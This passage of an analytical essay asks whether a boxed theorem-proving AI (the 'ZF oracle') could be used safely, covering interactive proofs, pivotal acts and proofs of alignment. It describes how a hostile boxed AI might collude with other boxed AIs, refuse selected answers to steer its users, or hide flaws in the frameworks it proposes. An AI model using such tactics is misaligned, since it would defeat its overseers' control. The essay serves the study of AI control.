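The other note withdrew the scheme: "This scheme doesn't work at all." It referred readers to comments by two LessWrong users, cousin_it and Wei Dai. The first worried about an AI that considers a very wide range of possibilities for what lies outside its box. Such an AI might work out that people run many boxed AIs, then conspire with the others, or it might act just as its operators were about to shut it off.

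In his comment, Wei Dai cited a puzzle from his *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). One agent wants paperclips and another wants staples, and the millionth digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe. If the digit is odd, the paperclip agent has control, but the universe can produce only 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, the staple agent has control of a universe that can produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either agent knows the digit, both would expect to gain by agreeing to swap control. The expected number of paperclips, for example, would rise from ½ × 10¹⁰ to ½ × 10²⁰. The digit turns out to be odd, and the staple agent asks for control because the two would have agreed to swap.

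The genies could reason in the same way. Before looking for a proof, none of them knows whether it will have to sacrifice itself or will benefit from another's sacrifice, so each might commit to a joint plan. The puzzle does not prove that a rational agent must honour such a commitment, but the safety of Christiano's scheme depended on showing that a rational agent would not honour it. The bit-by-bit method still works with an AI that answers whenever it can, but after the withdrawal Christiano had no argument that a hostile AI would behave that way.

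### Interactive proofs

In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022), Simon Fischer returned to the idea of proving every "no" and proposed using an interactive proof to avoid writing out an enormous one. The checker questions the AI repeatedly, choosing some questions at random. The exchange stays inside the box, and only the checker's conclusion comes out.

The small formula from earlier shows how this works. With x₁ fixed at 0, the checker can rewrite the formula as

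P(x₂, x₃) = x₂ · (1 − x₂x₃)

which is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other setting. The sum of P over the four settings of x₂ and x₃ is therefore the number of solutions that start with 0. The true number is 1. An AI that wanted to hide 010 would have to convince the checker that the number is 0.

1. The checker asks the AI to add up P over both values of x₃ and send the result as a polynomial in x₂. The correct reply is g(x₂) = 2x₂ − x₂², and g(0) + g(1) = 1. To defend its false total, the AI has to send a different polynomial h, with h(0) + h(1) = 0.
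2. The checker picks a random number r and asks the AI to justify the value h(r). Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, so h(r) is almost certainly wrong, and the AI now has another false claim to defend.
3. The AI sends a polynomial in x₃ to support h(r). The checker tests it at a second random number s, calculates P(r, s) directly, and compares the two.

If the checker draws its random numbers from about a million possibilities (doing the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime), the lie has at most about a three-in-a-million chance of succeeding. An honest AI defending a true "no" always passes. The number of rounds grows with the number of variables in the formula, while the number of settings doubles with each added variable.

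Fischer notes that a checker that makes no random choices gains nothing from the conversation and can still confirm only the "yes" answers of NP problems. A fast checker that uses randomness the AI cannot predict can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP, so users could ask for the shortest solution, taking the first in dictionary order if there are several, and have the AI prove each "yes" and "no" along the way.

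The AI has to do the remaining work. If it does the additions in the example directly, it must cover every setting of the variables, which is infeasible for a formula with 300 variables. Even an AI that knew the formula had no solution would have to calculate the polynomials. Fischer did not know how much extra work the protocol would require, and warned that it might be too much even for a very advanced AI.

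Interactive proofs also don't force the AI to prove anything. In the example, it could no longer trick the users into accepting 101, but it could refuse to settle whether a solution starts with 0. Fischer considered this "a potentially fatal obstacle", because an AI could answer some questions and refuse to answer others until its users adopted a plan that served its purposes. Fischer suggested two remedies.

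The users could select among AIs by giving them problems of different estimated difficulty, then stopping or modifying any that failed on problems they should have been able to solve. This requires reliable estimates of difficulty, which people may not have for problems beyond their own abilities. Comparing AIs would also reveal little if they all withheld the same answers, as Yudkowsky's argument about cooperation suggests they might.

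Alternatively, the users could commit in advance to a plan that specifies what they will ask after each possible response. The AI could not then prompt them to improvise, but its silences would still determine which branch of the plan they followed, so they would have to find every branch acceptable. Fischer himself cautioned that people might not be able to devise such a plan that led to a pivotal act.

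## Whether a decisive task can be stated as a theorem

Bob accepts that Alice's complete system might be safe, then calls it useless. His argument has three premises:

1. The device settles only statements that people chose and wrote out beforehand.
2. A pivotal act would need a statement whose proof, or whose answer recovered bit by bit, lets people do something decisive that they cannot do now.
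3. Nobody has named such a statement.

These premises show only that the device has no known decisive use, not that it is useless. Arbital's entry on pivotal acts says that a reader may think of a clever use tomorrow, in which case MIRI would make the ZF oracle a high-priority research topic.

Yudkowsky made a similar promise in a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, another AI alignment researcher. The LessWrong user azsantosk collected the remarks in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*. Yudkowsky said that if a machine could save the world only by proving theorems, without having to explain them to anyone, building it would "immediately trump everything else". He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. People could then try to build a shallow prover that memorised a vast number of patterns and searched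 very deeply. He was not sure this would work, because human mathematicians pursue goals and subgoals, and a machine that did the same might generalise from proving theorems to manipulating people. He also said he did not know how to build such a prover without killing everybody.

A year later Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argued that there is no "pivotal weak act", a task modest enough for a safe AI yet powerful enough to stop every other AI from destroying the world. He also denied that an AI could produce any output that people could check and then safely use to save the world. A proof checker partly answers the second claim, because it can tell a valid proof from a convincing but invalid one without human judgement. But people still have to know that a proof of the statement it checks would make some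 action safe.

The failure to find a suitable theorem would be stronger evidence if many people had looked. azsantosk thought almost nobody was looking even for ways to make money with a mathematical AI, because the search requires deep knowledge of both mathematics and the field of application, and nobody could profit from the answer until such an AI existed.

An early attempt, asr's *What would defuse unfriendly AI?* (2011), asked whether either of two results about SAT would remove the threat. The first was a method for solving SAT problems that is provably the best possible but too slow to use. This would probably not help, since an AI can be dangerous without solving the hardest cases of SAT, just as people can design machines and win wars without solving them. The second was a practical method whose running time grows as the fourth power of the problem's size. That would give everyone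 a dependable version of the ZF oracle, with no hostile mind inside to withhold answers. But it would also help people break codes and build stronger AI, and users would still need to know what to ask.

### Faster mathematics

Alice suggests asking whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she answers that the device could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob agrees that it would have put some fields decades ahead. But Yudkowsky has him estimate that MIRI's field would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month", because most of the work is thinking up theorems. MIRI's researchers have almost never been held up for more than about a week by not knowing whether an exact statement was true.

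If proving theorems takes a share p of all research time, a device that does it instantly speeds up the research by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If the device saves one month in ten years, p is 1/120 and the research goes less than 1% faster. The research would go twice as fast only if proving theorems took up half of that time.

This calculation leaves out the benefit of being able to test a conjecture in minutes, which would change how researchers work. They might write down twenty rival definitions of a safe agent, ask which have some desirable property, and drop the rest. The gain could then be much larger than Bob's estimate, although an AI that withheld selected proofs could influence which definitions they kept.

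The Riemann hypothesis has since provided a real case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It took the form of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. (Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZF, so this does not strictly answer Alice's question, but number theory rarely needs the extra strength.)

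Mathematicians were then in nearly the same position as users of the ZF oracle, since they knew the hypothesis was true but could not understand why. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, put the full argument at about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that an earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with AI help. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the version of 22 November reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

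But these mathematicians had the proof itself, which Alice's thermite would have destroyed. Within five days, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length. If number theorists eventually learn anything from the proof's methods, they would not have learned it from the verdict alone.

Arbital had long listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the events that would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Yudkowsky's reaction in November was gloomier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing the result to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Yudkowsky expected the methods to carry over to anything people can definitely test, including building better AI.

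The proof came from Claude, a general-purpose model, rather than the kind of shallow prover that Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2021. Alpöge described steering Claude to a promising setting before it "far outpaced" him near the finish. A narrow prover might have managed the same, but general systems did it first. None of these systems is a ZF oracle, because people talk to them and keep their proofs. Their success suggests that a boxed AI could prove very hard theorems, but it is no evidence that a box would hold a hostile AI.

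### Whether alignment has theorems waiting

Bob's estimate dates from the mid-2010s, and researchers have since tried to give mathematicians more to work on. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the view that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical". The mathematician Lionel Levine wrote *Math for AI safety* (2026) to invite colleagues into the field, and opened a public repository of further problems. Mario Brčić maintains a companion atlas that collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and records verdicts on proposed solutions. This looks like the supply of ready-made statements that Bob said MIRI lacked.

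The repository holds more than a hundred pages of problems in eight research agendas. Levine announced it in a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post about academics who fear that AI will make their work pointless. Another commenter there thought that many problems of this type were either ill-defined or too hard to make progress on, and gave the example of "counterlogicals", which concern what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. An agent may need such reasoning to ask what would happen if its own fixed program chose differently. No consistent mathematical world contains the falsehood, so researchers must first decide what properties a sensible answer should have, and the ZF oracle cannot decide that for them.

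An older list, *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), by the researcher Andrew Critch, is similar. It is for people "with a taste for theory-building", and its opening problem is to define "logical control", so a proof checker has nothing to check until someone supplies that definition.

Bob's estimate now looks too low for some parts of the field, since a researcher with Levine's list could use a ZF oracle for more than a week. But solving many problems would not be a pivotal act unless one of the solutions changed what people can safely build, and nobody has shown that any problem on the list would do that.

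### Designs that meet a specification

A more practical use of the oracle is to find designs. Users would write a specification, ask whether a design that meets it exists, and extract the design one bit at a time. Fischer listed what his interactive version of the oracle might supply this way and judged how much each item would matter.

| Task | Could the device do it? | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|
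| Software and hardware to order, security holes, codebreaking | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| More capable AI components | Probably | No |
| AI components that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Yes |

The tasks that people can specify are not decisive, and nobody yet knows how to specify the ones that might be.

Codebreaking fits the device best. Many encryption systems depend on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. This problem has only one answer, so the AI cannot steer its users to a different one by staying silent. If each prime has 1,024 binary digits, the users need about a thousand questions, plus a second question for each digit that the AI fails to prove is 0.

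azsantosk built a plan on this sort of power. The owners of a mathematical AI would use it to make at least $100 billion. They would then fund an international intelligence agency, with codebreaking among its tools, to find dangerous AI research, and would build support for an enforceable ban. azsantosk put the yearly budgets of the American intelligence agencies NSA and CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for an organisation as large as both for four years.

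A commenter replied that this was two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it. Plenty of clever people already work on the first. azsantosk agreed, and conceded that the most likely source of funds was a very rich backer, who could start without waiting for the AI. Codebreaking would help such an agency find secret projects, but persuading governments to stop them is a political task that can't be done by proving a theorem. Arbital likewise counts making a billion dollars on the stock market as an event that leaves the larger danger in place.

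Nanotechnology would matter far more. Arbital counts it as pivotal if it gives the operators a direct route to something like preventing hostile superintelligences. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, so a specification seems possible in principle, but exact calculations are feasible only for small groups of particles. A proof about a working device would therefore need approximations with guaranteed limits on their error. The specification would also have to exclude every unacceptable side effect, since a device can meet every listed requirement and still be lethal in some unlisted way. Fischer did not feel qualified to judge how hard the specification would be to write, or how much of the design work it would leave for the AI.

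A research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI addresses this problem. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of the acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The British research agency ARIA started a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this approach.

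The certificate can be trusted only as far as the model and the specification can. Suppose a proof shows that a delivery drone never flies within two metres of a person as long as the wind stays below 15 metres per second. The proof doesn't cover stronger gusts, or a parcel falling on somebody if the specification mentions only the drone. Engineers handle such gaps by testing and leaving wide margins, which works reasonably well for drones. The gaps are much harder to handle in a plan to stop the development of dangerous AI, where the model would have to cover how governments and companies respond. They are also more dangerous if the designer is hostile, because it may look for designs that exploit them.

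Work in this field has also been more modest than the programme's aims. When Kumar (2025) asked a Guaranteed Safe AI mailing list for open problems, Quinn Dougherty replied that it was hard to list them because much of Dougherty's own thinking was about "very rudimentary engineering" to get better performance out of models. Such engineering may be useful groundwork for verified software, but it does not supply the missing specification.

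### A certificate that an AI is aligned

If people could write down exactly what makes an AI safe, the ZF oracle's operators could ask for a proof that the code of an AI they had built meets that definition, or they could extract the code of an AI that meets it bit by bit. Christiano's encrypted box depended on a similar test for "friendliness", the older term for an AI having goals that are good for humanity.

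In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Yudkowsky doubted such a test because he expected proofs to protect the good intentions of trusted programmers while a simple AI rewrote itself perhaps a billion times. In his view, proofs could not put good intentions into a finished mind that came from an enemy, and checking such a mind would take considerably stronger methods.

Christiano answered that Yudkowsky was underestimating how much a superintelligent prover could help. People would need only a formal language in which they could define friendliness and the AI could find the proof. But he granted that this might be as hard as the original problem.

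Another commenter suggested that the AI could prove a more limited theorem, that a new program comes from a known friendly one through a series of changes that each preserve friendliness. The simplest such change makes the program faster and leaves every output the same. People can already state that exactly: for every input up to some size, program B gives the same output as program A in at most a thousandth of the steps. The statement can leave out human values because A already embodies them.

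A theorem that some much faster program is equivalent to a given program A may be the nearest thing to a decisive theorem that anyone can write down today. Arbital's example of a pivotal act, fifty scanned researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed, needs something of the kind. But nobody has a program A worth speeding up. A detailed scan of a human brain could provide one, though Arbital's list of possible catastrophes includes a scan that reveals how the brain works and so leads quickly to a dangerous brain-like AI. There may also be no equivalent program that is that much faster, or one may exist but have no proof of equivalence of manageable length.

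### When the AI proposes the theorems

Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest what to prove. It might, for example, show the researchers the form of a "tiling agent", an agent that can build successors and justifiably trust them to keep its goals. This would fix the shortage of theorems that Bob complained about, but it would also remove the restriction that made the device look safe.

Bob worries that the AI could offer a framework with a correct theorem attached and hide a fatal flaw in something the theorem does not cover. He mentions three known traps: an agent may let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominate its decisions ("Pascal's mugging"), come to believe that it is probably inside a simulation and act to please whoever it thinks is running it, or give in to blackmail. Researchers who built an AI on a flawed framework could hand control of it to somebody else, even though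 every proof was valid.

Letting the AI suggest a theorem also gives it far more outputs to choose from than a one-bit verdict does. A 1,000-bit statement takes only a few lines of text, but there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) such statements, and the AI needs only one that suits its purposes.

As a compromise, people could write 1,024 candidate theorems and let the AI name one that it can prove. The choice carries at most ten bits of information, and the researchers can examine every candidate before the run. This would help them find a promising direction in a long list, but it wouldn't help them come up with new ideas, which Bob considered most of the work.

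One commenter under Christiano's post suggested having the AI write a textbook on friendliness, with exercises, so that people could build a friendly AI themselves and understand why it worked. The commenter noted that a superintelligence with a motive to deceive its readers could exploit this. Several generations of researchers might each rewrite the book for the next, to try to break any manipulation in the original. Christiano replied that a book able to hijack its first readers could also make them write a similarly destructive one.

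Researchers already use AI to propose problems. Claude and GPT, OpenAI's model, drafted the hundred pages in Levine's repository, and Levine invited mathematicians to improve them. This is sensible with models that people mostly trust, but an AI that might be hostile could influence the field by choosing which problems to list.

### Whether one decisive act is the right demand

Bob's standard has critics too. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch argued against AI developers planning to change the world's course by a single act, such as forcibly shutting down everyone else's projects. Other companies and governments would have good reason to fear a developer with such a plan, and their fear would make cooperation harder and racing more likely. Critch also argued that even if the world needs a decisive change, a single developer doesn't have to make it, because many institutions could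 bring it about together, with AI developers contributing evidence and tools.

If Critch is right, premise 2 requires too much of the device. A ZF oracle might help prove that the software protecting AI models has no security holes, or that the equipment for monitoring an international agreement works as designed. Neither proof would be pivotal by Arbital's definition, and Bob would dismiss each as one more contribution to a big pool. Someone who expects safety to come from many partial measures has less reason to dismiss them.

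But for ordinary contributions, the ZF oracle would have to compete with other AI systems. The systems of 2026 can already prove hard theorems, and people can study, shorten and reuse their proofs. The oracle would add something only for theorems beyond any AI whose output people were willing to read.
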